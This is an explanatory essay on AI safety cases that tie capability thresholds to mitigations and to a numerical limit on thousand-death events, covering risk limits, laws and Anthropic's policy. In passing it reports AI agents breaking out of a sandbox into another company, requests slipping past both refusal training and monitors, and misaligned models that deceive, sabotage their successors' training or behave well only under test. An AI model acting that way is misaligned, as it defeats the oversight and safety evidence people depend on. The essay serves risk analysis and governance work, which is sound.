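# Safety cases that tie AI capability levels to required mitigations and to a very low probability of mass-casualty events

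## What a safety case is and what this kind has to show

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil installations and railways write them, usually because a regulator requires one before granting a license. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the researchers and government bodies that study those systems have begun to borrow the practice.

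Some of these safety cases concern models that might contribute to mass death, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer has to argue that the model has the protections its abilities call for, and that with those protections it is very unlikely to contribute to a thousand-death event (a single event or connected series of events that kills about 1,000 people or more). Several companies already have written rules for matching protections to abilities. Showing that the remaining chance of a thousand-death event is tiny is much harder, and nobody has an established method for it.

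### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is built to support one statement, the top-level claim. Sub-claims divide that claim into parts, evidence supports the sub-claims, and argument steps explain why the sub-claims together establish the top-level claim. In the following five-line example, which is invented and uses illustrative figures, a developer wants to sell access to Model M, a chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology.

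1. Top-level claim: over one year of sale to registered customers, the probability that Model M contributes to a thousand-death event is below one in a million.
2. Sub-claim: biological weapons are the only route by which Model M could plausibly contribute to such an event.
3. Sub-claim: on that route, the developer's protections keep the probability below one in a million.
4. Argument step: if no other route matters, and this one stays below the figure, then the total stays below it too.
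5. Evidence: outside experts' review of the possible routes, tests of what Model M can do, and records of hired attackers trying to get past the protections.

A reviewer could immediately object to line 4, even though it looks too obvious to write down. Suppose "no other route matters" means that each of twenty other routes adds only one in ten million. Together they add two in a million, which makes the top-level claim false. This is why the field insists on spelling the step out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fault one published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. The example used the claims–arguments–evidence layout, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also adopts. Engineers often use a diagram called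 Goal Structuring Notation instead, a tree that runs from the top-level goal down to test results. Both layouts make gaps in the argument visible but don't fill them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, did the most to set out what a safety case for AI would look like. It lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective has to be an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" describes a process and "the design meets the standard" describes a product, so neither qualifies. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so reviewers are to treat the system as unsafe until an argument convinces them otherwise.

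A safety case's scope is the set of conditions under which its argument holds. Buhl and colleagues illustrate how much it has to cover by sketching a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for suspected misuse and alerts a member of staff. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch allows for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some additional training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound, so the one-in-ten-million figure is best read as an example of the form an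 objective can take.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues write that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following fixed rules for product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company that only had to follow the rules had little reason to look for dangers they had missed. With a safety case, the company had to find the dangers itself and argue that it had dealt with them. Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail came to require an approved safety case before granting a licence. Defence, aerospace and makers of self-driving cars also adopted safety cases.

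It is less certain that safety cases make anything safer than their spread suggests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Critics say that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that the usual result is false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bad safety case, one written to approve a decision already made.

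Safety cases spread to AI quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. OpenAI took longer to commit. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

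Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases retain much of the method used in other industries. They argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in those industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers don't also adopt the techniques. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly assess whether a finished model is fit to release, whereas a conventional safety case starts when design starts and continues until the owner scraps the system. An aircraft, for example, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

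The complaint seems fair as a description of the literature, though Buhl and colleagues do recommend drafting the case during development and updating it after release. It matters especially for mass-casualty risk because some useful measures must be taken early. For example, a developer can limit what a model learns about weapons by changing the pre-training data, but cannot do so the week before launch. OpenAI's September guidelines address training, but, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they cover only the reinforcement learning stage and leave out both internal and public deployment.

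### Thresholds, limits and the two main arguments

A threat path is the chain of steps by which an AI system could contribute to a stated harm. For Model M, it might run as follows. Someone with ill intent and basic scientific training gets past the model's protections and obtains advice they could not have found or understood alone. They then acquire materials, produce a pathogen in the laboratory and release it, and the outbreak kills more than a thousand people. The model is involved only in the early steps, and the attempt can fail at any step.

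Developers use the threat path to identify which abilities to worry about. A capability threshold is a described ability at which stronger mitigations become necessary, and a capability level is the band between one threshold and the next. Google DeepMind's staff first trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then define each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need. Under version 2 of OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known threats.

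A risk limit, which people often confuse with a capability threshold, is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that the people responsible will accept. For Model M, the illustrative limit is one in a million per year. The threshold describes the model rather than what might happen in the world, so Model M could be well past the novice threshold and still pose less risk than the limit allows, for example if the developer gave access only to ten vetted scientists. A model below the threshold could also exceed the limit if the developer had set the threshold too high.

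Mitigations, which are any measures that lower the risk, come between the two. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, checking customers' identities, delaying release, and securing the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief could run with every protection removed. The risk left after mitigations is the residual risk. If Model M without protections carried a probability of one in a thousand per year (again illustrative), the mitigations would have to cut it a thousandfold to reach the limit. Marginal risk is the risk that Model M adds to what would exist without it, and it may be small if the same help is available from textbooks or a rival's product.

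Developers rarely rely on a single mitigation. OpenAI describes several layers, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The weak point of any such scheme is a single cause that defeats several mitigations at once. For example, a disguised request might get past both the model's training to refuse and the monitor that reads the conversation.

A developer can now argue for safety in two main ways, and which one it can use depends largely on test results. In tests, novices working with Model L, an older and weaker system, get no further than novices with a search engine. The developer can therefore make an inability argument, that Model L is not capable enough to cause the harm even without mitigations. The same tests show a large difference for Model M, so the developer has to make a safeguard argument instead. This concedes that the model could contribute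 to the harm but holds that mitigations make this sufficiently unlikely. Buhl and colleagues call the nearest equivalent a control argument. They also list arguments that the system reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have vouched for it, and they note that none of these alternatives yet has well-established methods.

Both arguments have defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong. One could object to Model L's case that the testers prompted the model badly and missed what it can do, and to Model M's case that the hired attackers were less patient than real ones would be. A reader who takes such objections seriously is less confident that the argument is sound. That confidence is separate from the probability the argument states.

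Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, and expected those arguments to stop working as models improved. That point was already close when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, before mitigations, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Once a model can give that help, the safety case has to rely on safeguards, and the potential harm if they fail is greater.

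### A company's framework and a model's safety case

Most large developers already publish a safety framework, which resembles part of a safety case. A framework is a company-wide policy on what the company will do when any of its models reaches a given capability level. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, eleven committed to securing model weights, and all twelve promised some form of protection at deployment. A safety case, by contrast, is an argument that one particular system is safe enough.

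Following a framework perfectly does not prove that the risk is below one in a million, because the measures it requires may be too weak. Suppose the framework for Model M requires monitoring and strong weight security for any model past the novice threshold. If the developer installs both and an auditor confirms it, that proves only that the developer kept its word. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case built on a framework must also justify the framework, by explaining why following it avoids unacceptable risk.

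### The two links

A safety case of this kind has to show which mitigations the model's capability level requires and show that those mitigations keep the probability of an event causing a thousand deaths very low.

Linking capability to mitigations is not easy, but a developer can work on it by testing the model, having outsiders repeat the tests, and checking that each required measure is running. Testers can underestimate a model and authors can misplace a threshold, but further testing can reveal at least the underestimates. The link also appears in policy proposals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold.

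The safety case then depends on what "adequate" means. Company frameworks tend to define it by stating an aim. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's survey describes its required safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", and OpenAI's refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither phrase gives a number. Feakins and colleagues note that the vast majority of work on AI safety cases is also qualitative.

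The probability is hard to estimate mainly because no AI-caused event of this size has provided failure data. Engineers can run engines, pumps and valves until they break, count the failures, and combine the rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never occurred. AI developers have records of smaller failures. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) alone. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* noted in October 2026 that none of the recent AI incidents had caused catastrophic casualties, but this is very little evidence about probabilities of one in a million.

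A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that a model's yearly risk is very low. Suppose an observer thinks the true yearly risk from Model M is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a million, and a year then passes without a disaster. The chance of such a year was 99 percent if the higher figure is right and 99.9999 percent if the lower one is. The observer's belief in the lower figure should therefore rise only from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent, even though the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand.

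The developer also cannot fill the gap by measuring every step of the threat path, as the engine maker does with parts. It can count how often the monitor misses a planted request, but not how many people will try in earnest, how many of them would fail in the laboratory anyway, or how many people would die if one succeeded. Unlike engine parts, attackers adapt, and the product changes while the record is being collected. OpenAI says it doubts that AI safety cases can match those of aviation because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

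Buhl and colleagues suggested that early safety cases could avoid the difficulty by using a proxy objective, such as staying below a capability threshold, and move towards direct measures of risk as methods improved. This is a sensible way to begin, but the proxy is useful only if staying below the threshold keeps the probability of a thousand deaths very low, and someone still has to argue that it does.

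## Writing the claim: which harm, how likely and over what period

Before a developer can argue that the chance of a thousand-death event is very low, it has to write down its exact claim. The top-level claim for Model M was that over one year of sale to registered customers, the probability that the model contributes to a thousand-death event is below one in a million. To write that sentence, the developer had to decide how many deaths count, how unlikely the event must be, over what period, which copies of the model matter, and what "contributes" means. Changing any one of these decisions can make the claim far easier to support, sometimes without a casual reader noticing.

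### How many deaths

American lawmakers have mostly settled on a casualty threshold of 50 people. Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

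New York's original cut-off was higher than California's, at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition as California.

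In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft federal bill that also used the figure of 50. According to the summary of that report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If that summary is complete, the federal bill would not cover a nerve-agent attack planned with a model's help, however many people it killed, even though such an attack would count under California's law.

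The companies' own definitions set a much higher threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, described catastrophe as large-scale devastation and gave similar figures as examples. By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for governments to have the legal authority to block the deployment of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

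| Text | People | Money | Wording on likelihood | States a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | No |
| Draft federal bill, as reported | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" | No |
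| OpenAI's policy, version 2 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Risk must stay below an "unacceptable threshold" | No |
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | At least 1,000 killed | None | Unacceptable at one in ten million a year or more | Yes |

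The only row with a probability is an academic illustration. One lawyer could read "material" as one in a hundred and another as one in ten thousand. "Imminent" is an even stranger test for rare disasters. A constant one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an event that kills a thousand people would alarm most safety regulators, but few people would call it imminent.

Raising the number of deaths always makes a claim easier to support, because every event that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 50. A developer that shows the chance of at least 50 deaths is below some figure has shown the same for 1,000 deaths, but the reverse does not hold. A sound safety case about thousand-death events would leave open whether the model is likely to help someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)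 complains that even 50 is too high a bar for government action, since it excludes models that might kill only a few people, and that the short list of causes omits harms such as AI-powered fraud. This complaint is stronger against a law that sets the limit of the government's powers than against a safety case, because a developer can write other safety cases for smaller harms. But a developer that writes only the thousand-death case has not covered most of the ways its product could kill people.

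The definition of an event matters too. If one group releases the same pathogen in three cities and kills 400 people in each, no single release kills a thousand people, but together they kill 1,200. Model M's claim therefore covers a connected series of events as well as a single one.

### Why put a number on it

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They could define those thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* for setting risk limits as well.

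Their main argument is that a capability threshold is only a stand-in for the harm and may pick out the wrong ability. A company that sets thresholds for hacking and biology separately may also tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Stating both limits in expected deaths would expose the mismatch. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a high estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. It also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards can lock in poor ones.

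Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating the risk as the main objection to a risk limit. They add a reason specific to AI, which is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to attack and how capable they are. A limit also gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors judge different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure. That would help against deliberate manipulation but would do little about a shared bias. If five assessors each understate the probability of their step by half, multiplying their estimates gives 1/32 of the true probability.

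Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies use a limit to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that risk limits have the most direct connection to harm, but finds them hard to apply to AI for now.

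A safety case with a probability in its top-level claim relies more heavily on risk estimates than either document recommends. That is a good reason to distrust a confident "pass", but it doesn't seem to justify leaving the number out. A developer who writes that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk has also accepted some probability of disaster, but nobody else can tell what that probability is.

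Papers on AI risk offer little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues don't recommend one. They mention a company accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, but only to illustrate that every release involves accepting some risk. An actor who acquired a weapon would still need several more steps to kill a thousand people with it. Buhl and colleagues also give their figure of one in ten million only as an illustration.

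### A year of what?

A probability of harm needs a stated period, and industries use different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators instead express probabilities per reactor-year.

One in a billion per flight hour sounds far stricter than anything proposed for AI only because an hour is short. At that rate, an illustrative aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year has a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year. For a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, the yearly chance of at least one failure is about one in 330. An AI developer could likewise make a risk sound small by stating it per conversation. If Model M holds a billion conversations a year and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance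 of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the year is about 63 percent.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If someone gets crucial advice from Model M in November and releases a pathogen two years later, a claim about deaths within the year would not cover the deaths it causes. Model M's claim should therefore cover one year of *exposure*, meaning everything the model does in that year, and count the resulting deaths whenever they happen.

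The developer then can't lower the figure by choosing a short window for the deaths. But the estimate is harder to make, because the developer must consider what people will do with the advice long after they close their accounts.

### Which models, and which copies

The original claim for Model M covers only sale to registered customers. It excludes deaths that result from theft of the model's weights, from an employee misusing the model before release, or from the model's own actions while the company is using it internally. California's definition is wider, covering the development, storage, use and deployment of a frontier model. Model M's claim should be at least as wide, because leaving out theft omits the case in which the developer's safeguards offer the least protection.

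How strict a limit should be also depends on how many models share it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit has to be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the total risk. They give the example of rocket launches, where American regulators used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each at 30 in a million. The regulators then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total barely changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from one danger if it reduced the risk from another.

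The same arithmetic gives a more worrying result for AI. Suppose ten developers each run five models, and each model is allowed a probability of one in 100,000 a year. If every model uses its full allowance and the risks are separate, the total is about one in 2,000 a year. Keeping the total at one in 100,000 would limit each model to one in five million. A developer could also increase its own allowance by selling one system as five. A per-model limit is easy for a developer to argue about because the developer needs no information about other companies' products, but someone else has to track the total.

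The area the claim covers is simpler to decide. It has to be the whole world, because a model sold over the internet can contribute to deaths anywhere. Nuclear regulators can limit their goals to a fixed distance from a power station. Koessler and colleagues describe American safety goals that once considered individuals within one mile and the population within 50 miles.

### Total risk or added risk

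People could make and release a pathogen before AI existed. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills a thousand people would be one in a thousand without Model M. The developer could not then show that the *total* probability of such an attack is below one in 100,000, even if Model M added no risk. The developer can instead argue about marginal risk, the amount that Model M adds.

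Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system acting against its developer's wishes. They also insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, if Model M raises the probability from 100 in 100,000 to 101 in 100,000, the relative increase is only 1 percent, but the absolute increase is 1 in 100,000, which uses up all of a 1-in-100,000 limit.

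The hard part is deciding what the world would be like without the model. One test, borrowed from law, is whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. If five companies sell equally capable models, an attacker who used one could have used any of the others, so each company can say that its own model made no difference. All five could be right, even though the attack might have been impossible if none of the models had existed. Koessler and colleagues worry about a version of this in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

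Under SB 53, a model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes textbooks and search engines but not rival AI models. This makes each developer look responsible for some harm that would have happened anyway, and if all five companies report the same attack, adding up their figures counts it five times. Overcounting seems better than having all five report zero. Model M's claim will use the same baseline and extend it from information to any comparable help.

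### Where a number could come from

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have decided what level of risk is acceptable in three main ways. Most have copied limits from other industries. Some have looked at the risks people already run, such as those of driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators, for example, derived a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit.

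The most commonly copied figure, the one-in-a-million yearly risk of death that many regulators accept for an individual, is of little use here because an AI model exposes everybody. Applied to eight billion people, that limit would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. If an event that killed a thousand people at random across the world had a probability of one in 100,000 a year, it would give each person a yearly risk of about one in 800 billion, so the developer would meet the individual limit without doing anything.

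The targets for nuclear power and aviation, which look like the obvious models, have the same problem because neither limits how often a single event may kill a thousand people. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The aviation figure concerns the failure of an aircraft.

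The claim needs a limit on societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. Engineers draw such limits on a graph, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people, F, on the vertical axis. The limit is a line that slopes down to the right, so deadlier events must be rarer.

In Britain the usual starting point is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions. The criterion usually quoted from it is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. That gives one point on the graph. To reach 1,000 deaths, someone has to choose how steeply the line falls:

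$$F(1000) = \frac{1}{5000} \times \left(\frac{50}{1000}\right)^a$$

If *a* is 1, the allowed frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An event that kills 1,000 people must then be 20 times rarer than one that kills 50, which puts the limit at one in 100,000 a year. If *a* is 2, the allowed frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so the event must be 400 times rarer and the limit is one in two million a year.

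The choice of *a* is a moral judgement. With *a* at 1, multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 a year at both points, so a death counts the same whether it is one of 50 or one of 1,000. With *a* at 2, the product at 1,000 deaths is one twentieth of that, as though each death in the larger disaster mattered twenty times as much. One argument for the steeper line is that large disasters overwhelm hospitals and damage institutions, and another is that people dread them more. An objection is that twenty deaths in separate accidents are as bad as twenty deaths in one disaster.

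Existing limits vary too much for "the standard of other industries" to settle what limit AI should meet. Koessler and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues in which the acceptable frequency for an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. For British transport of dangerous substances, one in 10,000 was unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. Swiss regulators, dealing with fixed installations and tunnels, treated one in a billion as unacceptable. A limit of one in 100,000 would fall between the two British figures but be 10,000 times the frequency that the Swiss regulators considered unacceptable.

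### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator whose risk is below Britain's limit for unacceptable risk must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), unless it is already below the lower line for acceptable risk. This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace the rule to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

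In this example, which uses illustrative figures, Model M's developer estimates the added probability of a thousand-death event at eight in a million a year, below a limit of one in 100,000. A better monitor would halve that probability. If the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, the monitor would prevent 0.004 expected deaths a year, which is worth $40,000 at $10 million per death prevented. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the developer has to buy the monitor if it costs $400,000 a year or less.

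But a thousand-death event is one that kills at least a thousand people, and a pandemic could kill far more. If the average death toll were 100,000, the same monitor would be worth $4 million a year and the developer would have to pay up to $40 million. The decision depends heavily on the average death toll, which the top-level claim doesn't mention.

Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that the rule of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is vague and stifles innovation. It is certainly easier to apply to a guard rail than to a delay in releasing a model, because a delay also deprives customers of everything they would have done with the model. Still, ALARP suits a field with poor risk estimates, because some decisions are the same whichever estimate is right. If a monitor costs almost nothing and probably helps, the developer should install it whether the risk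 is eight in a million or eight in a billion.

Britain regulates societal risk less strictly than the graph suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large quantities of dangerous substances, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. Operators are expected to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements may wait until old plant needs replacing. Brightmine's *R2P2* explains that *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets out HSE's own criteria rather than instructions to companies. An AI developer that treated one in 100,000 as a hard limit would therefore be applying a British figure more strictly than the British guidance does.

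### Objections to a borrowed limit

The British criterion comes from the regulation of industrial sites. A chemical works can release only what it stores, and planners can count the people exposed, but the harm from an AI model has no such ceiling. If a developer extends the gentler line to a million deaths, the limit there is one in 100 million a year. On the steeper line it is one in two trillion. A model could meet the limit at 1,000 deaths and far exceed the one at a million, for instance if pandemics accounted for nearly all of its one-in-100,000 risk. A complete criterion would use the whole line. A single limit at 1,000 is a simplification that makes systems whose worst accidents are very large look safer than they are.

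The claim also leaves out benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that greater benefits can justify a laxer limit, and that copying another industry's limit may not work because AI's benefits may differ from those of any other industry. A model that speeds up vaccine research, for example, might prevent more deaths than it contributes to. This is a serious objection to using one limit for every system, but it doesn't justify letting each developer adjust the limit for its own product. The developer collects the revenue while other people bear the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits. Developers can also often separate the benefit from the danger, for example by giving vaccine researchers access to abilities that ordinary customers don't get.

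People complained about false precision in risk estimates long before AI. Writing about nuclear power, HSE acknowledged that many experts thought numerical risk estimates were too uncertain and too hard for the public to understand. It answered that people were worried about nuclear power and should be given an accurate account of the risks. That is a good answer where an accurate account exists. For AI, the worry is that a developer will produce a figure such as 0.7 in 100,000, compare it with the limit and announce that the system passes, when the true figure could be a hundred times higher.

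The limit on probability can be exact even when the estimate is uncertain, just as a speed limit of 50 is exact even if the speedometer is broken. The developer should report the estimate as a wide range and explain its width. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, a co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, describes the whole task of managing AI risk as making catastrophic incidents less frequent and easier to endure. People who think of the task that way already have a rate in mind, and it helps to know what it is.

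### The limit for Model M

From here on, the illustrative risk limit for Model M is one in 100,000 a year, replacing the one in a million used earlier to show the form of a claim. It comes from the HSE criterion and the gentler of the two lines. It is among the laxer limits one could defend, at twenty times the figure the steeper line would give and a hundred times the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustration. This makes it a useful test, because a developer that can't support a claim at one in 100,000 can't support a stricter one. ALARP applies below the limit, so a developer that reaches it still has to take any further measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction.

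The revised claim is clumsier than the original:

> One year of operating Model M adds less than one in 100,000 to the probability that a single event or connected series of events, anywhere in the world, kills about 1,000 people or more. This counts deaths whenever they occur, and includes those that result from use by customers, use inside the company, the model's own actions, or the theft of its weights during that year. The baseline is a world in which no foundation model offers comparable help.

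Each addition removes an easy way to make the claim true. If the new version is much harder to support, the developer can tell roughly how much the old claim relied on its wording.

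## How developers and regulators attach mitigations to capability levels

Model M's developer now has a numerical claim and must decide which mitigations a model with Model M's abilities needs. Developers of real models answer that question in their safety frameworks, which they wrote without a numerical target. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has specified what a developer should be able to argue at each capability threshold, which is close to stating the top-level claim of a safety case.

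### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists four thresholds. For each, it gives Anthropic's own plan and an industry-wide recommendation that frontier developers should make a "strong argument" for some conclusion about catastrophic harm. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning but doesn't promise to meet them by itself.

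A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. Model M would probably qualify, given how much it helped novices in tests. The developer should then argue that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that users can't reliably defeat the model's safeguards with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. It also expects precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control of third-party applications.

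For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers (separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the threshold but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

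Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons particularly concerns those that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through to use. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's current one. The argument is similar to the one for known weapons but has to hold against well-resourced teams. Anthropic thinks that would take security at roughly the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

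Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying threat paths, and share them with policymakers. Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons, but does not say so for novel ones.

The comparison with COVID-19 also leaves a gap for events that kill thousands of people. Suppose a model could help a skilled team develop a new chemical weapon likely to kill 5,000 people, but novices couldn't follow its advice. On a literal reading, that model might not cross either weapons threshold.

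A developer reaches the misaligned-systems threshold when it relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act independently and deceptively, so the threshold depends on use as well as capability. The worry is that these systems might commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this applies first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety. The developer should argue that its systems won't carry out such sabotage, and at first it can simply argue that they are unable to. As models improve, it has to add code review, monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

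Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind, built from eight claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, where misalignment means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Four sub-claims support it, but two of them go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak findings can add up to a strong one if they rest on separate evidence, but not if a single cause could make them all wrong, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

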